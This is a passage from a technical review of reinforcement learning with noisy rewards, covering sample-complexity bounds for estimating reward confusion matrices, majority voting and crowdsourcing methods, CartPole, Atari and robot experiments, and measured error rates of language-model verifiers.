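|S| × |A| × T / (ε² × (1 − γ)² × det(C)²) × log(|S| × |A| × T / δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and γ is the discount factor. Without noise, det(C) is 1, so noise multiplies the bound by 1/det(C)². If there is no discounting, T³ replaces T and the factor (1 − γ)² disappears, because the errors of all T steps must then add up to no more than ε.

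The proof starts by showing that no surrogate reward is larger in size than M × R<sub>max</sub> / det(C), where M is the number of levels and R<sub>max</sub> the largest reward. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality. If independent readings lie in a range of width w, the average of m readings misses its expected value by more than x with probability at most

2 × exp(−2mx²/w²).

The number of readings needed therefore grows with the square of the range. Errors from one phase carry over into the next, but discounting shrinks them, so the total error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of a single phase. Adding up the failure probabilities for all |S| × |A| × T averages produces the logarithm.

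The stated bound simplifies the one in the proof, where m grows with the larger of two terms. The first, 1/(1 − γ)², comes from learning where actions lead, and the second, M²/det(C)², comes from the noisy rewards. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 10,000. With two reward levels, the second is 4/J², which exceeds 10,000 only if J is below 0.02. So in long tasks, reward noise may not be the main reason recovery needs many samples.

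For two levels with equal error rates, the noise factor in the stated bound is:

| Flip rate | J | 1/J² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

These factors compare upper bounds, so they don't show exactly how much more data noise requires. But some tasks do require about 1/J² times as much. Suppose two actions give a reward of 1 on 45% and 55% of visits, and 0 otherwise. If noise flips each reward with probability 45%, the agent observes a 1 on 49.5% and 50.5% of visits. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many visits.

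### Why the determinant overstates the cost

Like the variance bound, the sample bound contains the factor 1/det(C)², so it too can be far too high when there are many levels. For the earlier sensor that has 17 levels from 0 to 1 and replaces 30% of its readings with a random draw, this factor is about 90,000.

The same proof works with the actual range of the surrogate values in place of the determinant, though Wang and colleagues don't make this substitution. The surrogate for this sensor is (observed reward − 0.15) / 0.7, which runs from −0.21 to 1.21. This range is 1.43 times as wide as that of the true rewards, so the agent needs only about twice as many readings as it would with true rewards. Even if the 17 rewards had other values, no surrogate could be more than about 1.8 times the size of the largest reward.

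The determinant is misleading because the proof uses a loose bound on the entries of C⁻¹. Each entry is the determinant of a smaller matrix divided by det(C), and the proof replaces the smaller determinant with 1, its largest possible value. For this sensor, the smaller determinants on the diagonal are only about 0.005, which nearly cancels the tiny denominator.

A small determinant can still mean that many more samples are needed. Suppose a sensor always reads 0 correctly, but reads 1 and 1.5 each correctly on only 50.2% of visits and as the other on the rest. Its determinant is 0.004, close to that of the 17-level sensor. But the surrogate reward is about −61 for an observed 1 and 64 for an observed 1.5, and the same calculation gives about 7,000 times as many samples. The range of the surrogate values is therefore a better guide to the number of samples needed than the determinant.

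### Estimating the matrix with labels

An agent with labelled examples can count errors directly. *Noise-corrected GRPO* contains a bound on how many it needs. If there are at least

2 × log(4/η) / (δ² × J²)

labelled examples of the rarer class, the estimate of J is within a fraction δ of its true value with probability at least 1 − η. (Here δ is a tolerance, not a failure probability.) The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that both estimated error rates are probably within δJ/2 of the true ones.

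The researchers used 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers to estimate the error rates of two reward models. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error in the estimate of J is 0.108. One model had estimated rates of FP = 0.216 and FN = 0.324, so its estimated J is 0.46 and the relative error is at most 23.5%. The other had FP = 0.020 and FN = 0.392, so its relative error is at most 18.4%.

These guarantees are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible error rates. Ordinary standard errors, calculated from the estimated rates, give margins of about 10% and 6%. The gap between the two approaches is also large at other noise levels. To estimate J to within 10% at 95% confidence, the agent needs this many labels per class:

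| Flip rate | Hoeffding bound | Standard-error estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,370 | 110 |
| 30% | 5,480 | 1,010 |
| 45% | 87,600 | 19,000 |

The requirement applies to each class separately. If a model answers only 5% of questions correctly, a random sample would need about 15,000 responses to include 747 correct ones, unless the designer balances the classes.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on the task. In Dr. GRPO, an error in the estimated rates only rescales the training signal, so a 20% error in J acts much like a 20% change in the step size. But if episodes vary in length, a small error in FP can reverse the agent's choice. In the earlier choice between a one-step job and 20 useless steps, the true FP is 0.1, and the agent chooses correctly only if its estimate is above 0.068. About 350 labelled low rewards make the estimate accurate enough. If the useless policy ran for 200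 steps, the estimate would have to be above 0.097, which would take about 38,000 labelled low rewards.

### Majority voting without labels

Without labels, an agent that uses majority voting must visit each pair often enough to guess its true reward. With two levels and equal error rates, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the majority of n readings is wrong with probability at most exp(−nJ²/2). For all K pairs to have the right majority with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

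n ≥ 2 × log(K/δ) / J².

Wang and colleagues divided CartPole into 80 states for collecting rewards, which gives 160 pairs with two actions. For a problem of that size and a 5% chance of failure, the requirements are:

| Flip rate | Visits per pair, by the formula | Visits per pair, by binomial probabilities | Total visits, by binomial probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 11 | 1,760 |
| 30% | 101 | 67 | 10,720 |
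| 45% | about 1,600 | about 1,160 | about 186,000 |

The CartPole agents trained for 10,000 steps. At a flip rate of 30%, that would not quite be enough to recover the noise rates even if the agent spread its visits evenly, which a learning agent doesn't do.

But the agent can estimate the matrix well even if some guesses are wrong. At a flip rate of 30%, with 21 visits per pair, a majority vote is wrong for about 2.6% of pairs, or four of the 160. These wrong guesses bias the estimated error rate by only 0.002, as in the earlier table. If half the pairs are high, the random error in each rate is about ±0.02 at 95% confidence, which is much larger than the bias. The 21 visits per pair add up to 3,360 readings, less than a third of the number needed to make every vote reliable.

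### Few visits to many pairs

The moment method needs only three visits per pair, but it may need a very large number of pairs. The table gives rough requirements at 95% confidence when the two error rates are equal and half the pairs are high, although the agent doesn't know that either condition holds. The figures come from the standard large-sample approximation for the frequencies of one, two and three 1s.

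| Flip rate | Pairs needed for J within 10% | Pairs needed for FP and FN each within 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 470 |
| 30% | 1,600 | 10,700 |
| 45% | 330,000 | 2.7 million |

Raising the flip rate from 30% to 45% divides J by 4 and multiplies the last column by about 250, close to 4⁴. With ground-truth labels, the last column would rise only from about 900 to 1,060 examples per class.

The fourth power arises because the agent must infer the rates from differences between pairs. The variance of t, a pair's probability of giving a 1, is proportional to J². To separate FP from FN, the agent divides an estimate of the skewness of t by this variance. As J shrinks, the division magnifies the sampling error by 1/J², so the agent needs 1/J⁴ times as many pairs to compensate. A better algorithm would not help much, since three visits per pair give no information beyond the three frequencies.

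Visiting each pair more often greatly reduces the number of readings needed. At a 30% flip rate, the moment method uses about 32,000 readings to estimate each rate to within 0.03. Majority voting with 21 visits to each of 160 pairs is slightly more accurate with about a tenth as many readings. With that many visits, majority voting identifies the true level of nearly every pair, so the readings are almost as informative as labelled ones.

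*Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) proves that in grouped mixtures, estimates of the components improve with the total number of observations, while estimates of the mixing proportions improve only with the number of groups. Here the groups are pairs, the components are the rows of C, and the mixing proportions are the shares of pairs at each level. An agent with few pairs can therefore learn C accurately by revisiting them. It can't learn the shares precisely, but it doesn't need them to correct its rewards.

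That result does not apply to every way of fitting a mixture. Ritchie and colleagues' main theorems show that their estimates converge to the true components, but not how fast.

### Guarantees from crowdsourcing

The most detailed theory of estimating error rates without ground-truth labels comes from crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same items. An item corresponds to a state-action pair and a worker to one visit, as with Dawid and Skene's patients and clinicians, but unlike visits, workers each have their own confusion matrix.

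*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives a two-stage method with guarantees for both stages. The method first divides the workers into three groups and estimates the matrices from the frequencies of pairs and triples of labels, much as in the eigenvalue method above, then refines the estimates with EM. The guarantee needs only one round of EM, provided the first stage is accurate enough.

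If there are also enough workers per item, then for a class that makes up a share w of the n items, the squared error in the row for that class of a worker's matrix falls as 1/(wn), up to a logarithmic factor. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate. Since wn is the number of items in the class, the method does almost as well as one given every true label.

The condition on the first stage is much weaker evidence about practical costs. The number of items it requires is proportional to

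k⁵ / (ε² × w<sub>min</sub>² × σ¹³),

multiplied by a logarithm. Here k is the number of classes, w<sub>min</sub> is the share of the rarest, ε is the allowed error, and σ is the smallest singular value of the table of paired readings (table A in the eigenvalue method). For two equally common levels with 30% flips, σ is J²/2 = 0.08, so this expression is above 10¹⁶ even if ε is 1. The three-visit calculation required about 10,700 pairs for an error of 0.03. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition might be improvable.

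Their experiments also suggest that EM can work without the first stage. On 1,000 artificial tasks with two possible answers, 100 simulated workers each labelled about 20% of the tasks. EM got 7.64% of the answers wrong when it started from the first-stage estimates and 7.65% when it started from a majority vote. Majority voting alone got 18.85% wrong. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows theoretically that a single update from the first-stage estimates is enough to make the error rate fall at the best possible exponential rate.

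The number of workers per item has a lower limit too. Zhang and colleagues prove that with too few workers, any method gets a constant fraction of the items wrong, even when given every matrix. For two levels with 45% flips, the threshold is about 12 readings per item. This threshold grows roughly as 1/J², like the number of visits needed for majority voting. An agent that needs to know the true reward of each pair must therefore take at least that many readings of it, whether or not the agent knows C.

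Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study a simpler model with two equally common answers, in which each worker makes both kinds of error at the same rate. A worker's reliability is then 1 minus twice the error rate, which is J. Their algorithm compares three workers at a time. If workers i, j and k make independent errors, the correlation between the answers of i and j is J<sub>i</sub>J<sub>j</sub>, so

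J<sub>k</sub>² = (correlation of i and k) × (correlation of j and k) / (correlation of i and j).

The number of tasks needed for an error of ε provably grows as 1/(a⁴ε²), where a is roughly the reliability of the best two workers available to check any third. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

This is the same fourth power as in the three-visit calculation, but the lower bound does not apply directly to rewards, because its hardest case has one nearly perfect worker and two weak ones, which can't happen if every visit shares the same matrix. If an agent knew that its two error rates were equal and that half the pairs were high, it could estimate J from how often two readings agree, and the number of pairs needed would grow only as 1/(J²ε²). The fourth power applies when FP, FN and the share of high pairs are all unknown.

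### Guarantees without repeated visits

An agent that rarely returns to the same state has to learn from similar ones. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) give the closest guarantee for this case in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. They study ordinary classification, where each input has one noisy label, and say their bounds are, to their knowledge, the first finite-sample guarantees for estimating the matrix.

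For each class, their method trains a program to select inputs that probably belong to that class, and requires the program to accept a minimum share of inputs. The method then counts the noisy labels of the accepted inputs. The practical versions train the program on half of the data, then use the other half to set how selective it is and to count the labels.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in each entry for a class is at most

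C<sub>T</sub> × (R + E) + √(2 × log(k/δ) / N).

N is the number of accepted inputs used for counting, and k is the number of classes. R is the smallest share of wrong inputs that any selection rule could achieve, and E measures how far the learned rule falls short of the best one. C<sub>T</sub> is 2 divided by a margin that measures how much more often the correct class produces its own label than any other class does. With two levels, that margin is J.

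In the running example, J is 0.6 and C<sub>T</sub> is 3.3. If R + E is 0.01, the first term is 0.033. With 10,000 accepted inputs and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.027. More data shrinks the second term but can't remove R, which reaches zero only if some inputs belong to the class with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to it. Deterministic rewards meet this requirement, as long as the method doesn't have to accept more inputs than the class contains. The agent must still learn a good selection rule from noisy rewards, and E can remain large if similar states have different true rewards.

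The method avoids a serious weakness of anchor searches, which have to estimate the label probabilities at a single input. The worst-case error of such an estimate falls very slowly as data is added if inputs have many features. With ten features and a moderately smooth relationship between inputs and labels, halving this error can take about 4,000 times as much data, while halving the counting error in the new bound takes four times as much. In experiments on images of letters and digits, the new method kept improving with more data, while the error of an anchor search levelled off.

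The practical algorithms also have guarantees, but one is very loose. For the version that sets a threshold on a classifier's scores, the constant 2 under the square root becomes 1,000. With two levels and 100,000 inputs for counting, the method would have to accept almost 19,000 of them before the bound on the error fell below 1, which is the largest error a probability estimate can have. The other version, which trains a classifier with a penalty for rejecting inputs, has a much smaller constant.

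### The missing end-to-end bound

None of these results covers the whole process of estimating C from noisy rewards and then learning a policy. Wang and colleagues say their guarantees cover estimated surrogate rewards, but their theorems assume that C is known. The crowdsourcing and classification papers bound the error in the estimated matrix but do not cover learning a policy with it.

A rough calculation can connect the two parts. Suppose the agent estimates C from one set of readings, fixes the estimate, and learns from fresh readings. With two levels, an error of e in each rate shifts the average corrected reward by at most e/J, using the estimated J. The shift adds up to at most e/(J × (1 − γ)) over a discounted episode, so choosing the policy that looks best loses at most twice that amount. To keep the loss below ε, the agent needs

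e ≤ ε × J × (1 − γ) / 2.

With γ = 0.95, the largest possible total reward is 20. For ε = 1 and 30% flips, each rate must be accurate to 0.01, which takes about 96,000 pairs with three visits per pair. At 45% flips, each rate must be accurate to 0.0025, which takes about 390 million pairs. The number of pairs now grows as 1/J⁶ because a smaller J makes the rates harder to estimate and makes the correction more sensitive to errors in them.

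Frequent revisits make the problem much more manageable. If the agent can work out the level of nearly every pair, the same accuracy takes about 8,100 readings at each level with 30% flips and 150,000 with 45%. Spread over 160 pairs, half of them high, that is about 100 or 1,900 visits per pair. In comparison, an agent that knew C but averaged the surrogate rewards of every pair separately would need about 8,100 visits to each pair for the same accuracy at 30% flips. Estimating C would then add little to the total, since all the pairs share one matrix. (With deterministic rewards, the agent could round each average to the nearest level and stop much sooner.)

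Turning this sketch into a theorem about an ordinary learning agent would be harder. The agent usually estimates C and learns its policy from the same readings, so errors in the two are correlated. Phased Q-learning can also sample any pair from the simulator, while an ordinary agent visits only the pairs its policy leads it to and has to explore to reach a rare reward level.

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) solves part of the problem. It studies an agent that asks a person about rewards without knowing how noisy the answers are. The agent guesses a noise margin of 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, until a check on the learned reward succeeds. The number of questions grows as the inverse square of the margin, and guessing the margin adds only a logarithmic factor. But the agent needs only a lower limit on the margin, not a confusion matrix.

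Lower bounds for the whole process are also missing. *CRIMED* (2023) proves lower bounds for bandits, which are single-step decision problems, under random corruption of unlimited size. Those bounds are on the reward an agent loses while learning, and the corruption need not follow a fixed table of flips between reward levels.

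## How well does recovery work in games and control tasks, where states rarely repeat?

Majority voting needs several readings of the same state-action pair, but in most games and control tasks an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. A CartPole state is four continuous numbers. In the Atari games that Wang and colleagues used, a state is a stack of four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 pixel values. When a pair has only one reading, that reading is always the majority, so voting detects no errors. The first version of their paper gave no Atari results with an estimated matrix because the state space was too large for the method.

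### Merging similar states

To get around this, they treat similar states as one. For CartPole, they divide the observed quantities, such as speed and angle, into ranges, which gives the 80 states mentioned earlier. The agent still learns its policy from the exact values and uses the 80 states only to collect readings.

Merging states is safe only if they have the same true reward. Suppose a merged state covers situations whose true reward is 1 on 80% of visits and 0 on the rest. Even with a perfect sensor, the agent would guess 1 and count the other 20% of readings as false negatives, mistaking real differences in reward for noise. CartPole avoids this problem because every step has a true reward of +1, so any way of merging states would work.

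Pendulum also has continuous rewards, from about −16.3 to 0. Wang and colleagues replaced each reward with the highest value in its interval, using the 17 intervals of length 1. This keeps the number of levels in the matrix manageable but loses some detail. Rewards of −0.9 and −0.1 both become 0, so the rewards no longer distinguish a slightly tilted pendulum from an almost perfectly balanced one.

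For Atari, the later version of the paper treats 32 adjacent screen images as a single state. The agent keeps the readings for the latest 1,000 of these states and re-estimates the matrix every 100 steps.

A rough calculation suggests why this crude grouping can work, even though a game can award a point on one frame and nothing on the next. Suppose nearly every frame has a true reward of 0, as is common in these games, and noise flips 30% of rewards. In almost every group, most of the 32 readings are then 0, so the agent guesses 0 and correctly estimates FP at about 0.3. In about 1% of groups, 1s win the vote by chance. These groups have nearly as many 0s as 1s, so the agent estimates FN at about 0.47 instead of 0.3. After the correction, a true 0 still averages about 0 and a true 1 averages about 1.8, so the correction removes the harmful constant and gets only the scale wrong.

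### Scores with known and estimated matrices

Wang and colleagues trained five learning algorithms on CartPole with flipped rewards, with three random seeds per setting. The scores below are averages over the five algorithms in the last 30 episodes, out of a maximum of 200.

| Flip rate | Raw reward | True matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 162 | 166 | 168 |
| 0.3 | 130 | 152 | 158 |
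| 0.7 | 23 | 159 | 162 |

The correction makes little difference at a flip rate of 0.1, but at 0.7 training succeeds only with it. On Pendulum, correcting with an estimated matrix also beat using the raw reward at noise weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The noise weight is the share of a random noise matrix that the researchers mixed into the identity matrix. With two reward levels and symmetric noise, it equals the flip rate. At a weight of 0.3, one algorithm's average score rose from −4.52 to −1.36, and another's from −1.23 to −1.05.

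The Atari agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, for 50 million steps on most games. The first version of the paper reports these mean scores over five games, with the same flip rate in both directions:

| Flip rate | Raw reward | True matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,044 | 3,423 |
| 0.3 | 1,180 | 1,731 |
| 0.7 | 297 | 1,951 |
| 0.9 | 589 | 3,429 |

The scores with the true matrix are nearly the same at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. A sensor that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, and the surrogate rewards have exactly the same distribution in both cases.

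At flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the true matrix raised the mean score by 67.5% and 46.7%. The final paper, which adds results with estimated matrices, reports gains of 84.6% and 80.8%. But on Phoenix and Seaquest at a noise weight of 0.3, agents with an estimated matrix did no better than agents with the raw reward. Even the true matrix lowered the Seaquest score at that weight, from 728 to 409.

These percentages compare mean scores, so games with high scores dominate them. At a flip rate of 0.1, Phoenix and Carnival accounted for 78% of the total gain from using the true matrix, while Alien's score fell slightly.

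### Can an estimated matrix beat the true one?

On CartPole, using the estimated matrix gives a higher average score than using the true matrix at all three flip rates. This is surprising because the estimate should be no more accurate than the true matrix.

Much of the difference could be chance. Across the 15 combinations of algorithm and flip rate, agents using the estimated matrix scored higher than those using the true matrix in eight, lower in six and the same in one. On Pendulum, agents using the true matrix scored higher in all four comparisons. The Atari results also show how much scores vary between runs. Flip rates of 0.3 and 0.7 should be equivalent for an agent that knows the matrix, yet its scores on Phoenix and Seaquest differed by about 20%.

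A larger test also found no consistent advantage. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) reran the method with 50 seeds on a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 500. They report the results in *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their paper on learned reward classifiers. Agents trained with the estimated matrix scored higher than those trained with the true one at noise ratios of 0.1 and 0.4, and lower at 0.2 and 0.3. Only the gap at 0.1 (340 against 264) was as large as two standard errors.

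Wang and colleagues also found that, with slight noise, agents sometimes learned faster from corrected rewards than from true ones. They suggest that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* offers some theoretical support, finding that zero-mean reward noise makes an agent's policies more diverse during training. Corrected rewards differ from true rewards by this kind of noise, which could explain why they sometimes work better. It doesn't explain why correcting with an estimated matrix would beat correcting with the true one, since both leave such noise in the reward.

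CartPole is also a weak test of the estimate's accuracy, because an agent using an inaccurate matrix can still earn a perfect score. If the true flip rate were 0.3 and the agent estimated 0.2, its corrected rewards would average 0.75 per step instead of 1, but keeping the pole up would still be the best policy.

### The unexplained results at a flip rate of 0.7

With an estimated matrix, four of the five algorithms scored between 172 and 191 on CartPole at a flip rate of 0.7, even though majority voting should fail at that rate because most readings are −1.

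The paper's appendix does not explain this. It gives two versions of the full algorithm, one that empties the lists of readings after each estimate and one that keeps them up to a maximum length. Both take a majority vote, and the majority is −1 in both cases. The instructions published with the code, *RL with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020), list the commands for running the experiments but do not describe the estimation step.

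The code may have allowed only +1 as a guess, which could explain the result but would amount to using ground truth. Nothing in the paper confirms this, so the result remains unexplained and is poor evidence that label-free recovery works when most readings are wrong.

Other experiments do not settle the question. Wang and colleagues report no Pendulum scores for an estimated matrix at a noise weight of 0.7, and the CartPole rerun with 50 seeds covered noise ratios only up to 0.4.

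### Replacing the vote with a classifier

Chen and colleagues use the neural network described earlier, which they call a distributional reward critic, to predict the observed reward from a transition (a state, an action and the next state). The network learns from similar transitions, so no transition has to repeat and they don't have to merge states by hand.

They first extend the confusion matrix to continuous rewards. Their generalised confusion matrix divides the reward range into equal intervals and moves a reward from one interval to another at random, but keeps its position within the interval. With intervals of length 1, a true reward of 2.3 might move from the interval 2–3 to the interval 5–6, and the agent would observe 5.3. They prove that this model can approximate any noise within the reward range to within the length of one interval.

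The basic method requires the reward range and the number of intervals, but not the matrix. In each round of training, it works as follows:

1. Convert each observed reward into the number of its interval.
2. Train the network to predict that interval from the transition.
3. Take the network's most probable interval as the true one.
4. Shift the observed reward by the distance between its own interval and the predicted one.
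5. Give the shifted reward to the learning algorithm.

If the network predicts the interval 2–3 for the example above, the method shifts the observed 5.3 down by 3 and recovers 2.3 exactly. Recovery is exact because errors in the noise model always move rewards by whole intervals. If a real sensor read 2.3 as 5.0, the method would return 2.0.

The method also assumes diagonal dominance, meaning that the true interval is the most common reading for each transition. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a sufficiently flexible network recovers the true reward as the number of samples of every state-action pair goes to infinity. In that limit, the network's output for a pair is the row of C for that pair's true level. But continuous tasks don't provide repeated samples of every pair, so the method relies on similar transitions having similar rewards. A network that memorised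 each transition would return the observed reward, failing in the same way as a majority vote with one reading per pair.

### A loss that respects the order of rewards

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the observed class a low probability. Cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so when the observed reward falls in interval 10, predicting interval 1 gives no higher a loss than predicting interval 9 with the same confidence. This can be a problem early in training, when the agent has received mostly low rewards and the classifier may misclassify a rare high reward as low.

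The preprint, which used ordinary cross-entropy, showed signs of this. In one HalfCheetah experiment, the classifier's loss was very low and nearly all the true rewards fell in a few intervals. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network had started to predict the same interval for every input.

The published method uses ordinal cross-entropy instead, multiplying each sample's loss by

1 + |predicted interval − observed interval| / (number of intervals − 1).

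The multiplier is 1 when the prediction matches the reading and 2 when they lie at opposite ends of the range. Chen and colleagues describe this change as critical in their experiments.

The weighting has a theoretical drawback, because the network learns a version of the row of C that exaggerates distant readings. Suppose the true reward lies in the lowest interval, and the sensor reports that interval 40% of the time and the highest one 35% of the time. When the network predicts the lowest interval, the loss doubles the weight of the highest, from 35 to 70, which moves the prediction to the highest interval. The weights then favor the lowest interval again, so the prediction can keep switching between the two even though the most common reading is correct. This cannot happen if every wrong interval is less than half as common as the right one, as when errors spread evenly over many intervals.

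### Choosing the number of intervals

The number of intervals the noise uses is often unknown. If the classifier uses a different number, its intervals generally don't line up with those of the noise, and the shifted rewards are slightly wrong. The error disappears if the classifier uses a multiple of the true number, but more intervals leave fewer samples in each.

The general version of the method infers the number of intervals from the training loss. For example, if the observed reward for a single transition falls in one of three intervals with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.90. If the classifier merges the first two intervals, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the minimum falls to 0.33. But if it splits each interval in half, the minimum stays at 0.90, because the observed reward can still take only three values. The loss therefore rises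 with the number of intervals until that number reaches the true one, then levels off.

Chen and colleagues train several classifiers, each with a different number of intervals. After each round, the method goes through them in order of size, finds the first step where the loss rises by more than it did at the previous step, and gives a vote to the classifier just before that step. For example, if the losses were 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95, the fourth classifier would get the vote, because the loss rises by 0.01 from the third to the fourth and by 0.04 from the fourth to the fifth. Older votes count for less, and the method uses the classifier with the highest total to correct the rewards.

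The loss levels off because this type of noise moves rewards by whole intervals. When the noise varies smoothly, finer intervals keep capturing more variation and the loss keeps rising, so there is no true number of intervals to find.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the true number of intervals gave the best results when that number was 5 or 10. Multiples of the true number almost always did worse, although in theory they allow perfect recovery. With 20 true intervals, performance started to fall before the classifier's number of intervals reached 20, probably because it had too few samples per interval. The method must also estimate the reward range, which it does from the 1st and 99th percentiles of rewards in the latest 20 rounds. Excluding older rounds was important, as the HalfCheetah scores reported earlier show.

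### Results on simulated robots

The main experiment used four simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d (which has two legs) and Reacher (an arm that moves to a target). Chen and colleagues divided the rewards into 6, 10 or 16 intervals and moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the readings to random intervals, which gives 48 settings. Their approach scored best, or at least 95% as well as the best, in 44 settings, while the best baseline did so in 11.

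These are the HalfCheetah scores with 10 intervals, averaged over 50 seeds:

| Readings moved | Raw reward | True matrix | Classifier, intervals known | Classifier, intervals inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,522 | 2,196 | 2,739 | 2,528 |
| 30% | 1,803 | 1,522 | 2,705 | 2,399 |
| 50% | 948 | 763 | 2,279 | 2,259 |
| 70% | 102 | 134 | 1,373 | 1,618 |

The advantage grows with the noise. At 10% noise, the classifier that infers the intervals does no better than the raw reward, but at 50% it scores more than twice as high. The classifier adds a modest amount of computation, with a training run taking 34 minutes instead of 26.

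The classifiers still failed in some settings. With six intervals and 70% of readings moved, agents on HalfCheetah scored −3 when the classifier was given the intervals and 540 when it inferred them. With 16 intervals, both scores were over 2,000. When there are fewer intervals, each wrong one receives a larger share of the errors, so the true interval is harder to identify.

Chen and colleagues also ran the classifier on CartPole, in the same experiment that retested the matrix method:

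| Noise ratio | Raw reward | True matrix | Estimated matrix | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 394 | 264 | 340 | 455 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 382 | 364 | 455 |
| 0.3 | 278 | 352 | 324 | 435 |
| 0.4 | 252 | 228 | 252 | 332 |

The classifier did best at every noise level. The estimated matrix beat the raw reward at only two of the four levels, and neither gap reached two standard errors. These results support the matrix method much less than the original CartPole scores did, though task length, training time and implementation also differed.

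### Why a classifier can beat the true matrix

On the simulated robots, the classifier given the intervals outscored an agent given the whole matrix in 43 of the 48 settings. The five exceptions were all on Hopper, with gaps of about 2% or less.

The main reason is variance. A surrogate reward depends only on the latest reading and is correct only on average, whereas a classifier that identifies the right interval returns the same correct reward every time.

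In Pendulum, all true rewards lie within 17 units of one another. Suppose a sensor replaces 90% of readings with one of the 17 intervals, chosen evenly at random. The surrogate reward for a true reward in the middle of the range then has a standard deviation of about 46. But the correct interval is still the most common reading, at 15% compared with 5% for each of the others, so a classifier with enough similar transitions can identify it and remove the noise completely.

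In the Pendulum experiment at a noise ratio of 0.9, agents with the true matrix scored −1,192, worse than the −786 of agents with the raw reward. The classifier scored −438, better than both but far below the roughly −150 it achieved at lower noise.

Coarse rewards are probably another reason. The surrogate has one value per interval, while the classifier preserves a reward's position within its interval. On HalfCheetah with 10% of readings moved, agents given the true matrix scored 1,645 with six intervals, 2,196 with 10 and 2,379 with 16. The share of wrong readings stayed the same, so finer intervals seem to account for much of the improvement.

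On Walker2d, the true matrix gave lower scores than the raw reward in all 12 settings. One possible cause is that the noise itself helped. Chen and colleagues note that random rewards were positive on average for Hopper and Walker2d, which encouraged the robots to stay upright longer. An unbiased correction removes this encouragement. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the true matrix usually improved scores on Hopper.

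### How well returns measure recovery

Nearly all of these experiments measure a method's performance by return, the total true reward the trained agent earns. Return is a poor measure of how accurately an agent has recovered the noise. In the preprint, agents trained on completely random rewards still reached 59% of the noise-free score on both Hopper and Walker2d. HalfCheetah and Reacher are better tests because agents trained on random rewards did very badly on them.

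Few experiments measure the estimated matrix directly. Wang and colleagues plot the estimated error rates for CartPole, but only one true reward level occurs there, so this tests only one row of the matrix. Their small decision process with changing noise tests both rows, but its states repeat often. Chen and colleagues use their network's outputs only to correct rewards. They could also estimate C by averaging those outputs over all transitions with the same predicted interval, after undoing the effect of the ordinal weights, but their scores do not show how accurate that estimate would be.

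Chen and colleagues also used artificial noise, and in the main experiments they generated it from the same model that the method assumes. When they used continuous noise, such as random values from a bell curve, the method's advantage nearly disappeared. In the preprint, the classifier won or tied in 27 of 48 settings, compared with 24 for Romoff and colleagues' learned average.

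## How are error rates estimated for language-model verifiers?

A given answer to a mathematics problem is always right or always wrong, so the true reward of a response is deterministic, as majority voting, EM and the moment method all require. A verifier usually gives one of two verdicts, which leaves only two error rates to estimate. But the three methods also need repeated, independent verdicts on the same response, which verifiers rarely provide.

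### Why re-reading does not help

A rule-based checker gives the same verdict each time it checks a response, so label-free methods estimate both of its error rates as 0. A language-model verifier samples its output at random, so its verdict can change between calls. Repeated calls reveal this randomness but not the mistakes the verifier makes every time. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of calls. If it has an 80% chance of being right on each response, a majority vote of three calls is right about 90% of the time. If it is always right on 80% of responses and always wrong on the rest, the majority vote is still right 80% of the time.

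Liu (2026) shows that two labelled calls per example can distinguish these cases. Both calls are right 64% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. Without labels, the designer can see only whether the calls agree, and in the second case they always agree, as they would with a perfect verifier.

GRPO collects many responses to each prompt, so the prompt could also be treated as the repeated item, but its acceptance rate alone does not determine the verifier's error rates. Some of the responses are right and others wrong, so the prompt behaves like a pair with a stochastic reward. Its acceptance rate is FP + J × (the model's success rate), and many combinations of these three unknowns give the same value.

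Errors on the same prompt also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight responses to the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight such verdicts provide about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. A labelled sample for estimating error rates should therefore cover many prompts, with few responses to each.

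### Measured error rates

Researchers have mostly measured verifier errors by comparing verdicts with labels. The MATH-500 rates given earlier appear below with the rates for three reward models, which are neural networks that score responses. *Noise-corrected GRPO* measured the reward models' error rates on GSM8K and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Verifier | Data | FP | FN | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
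| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
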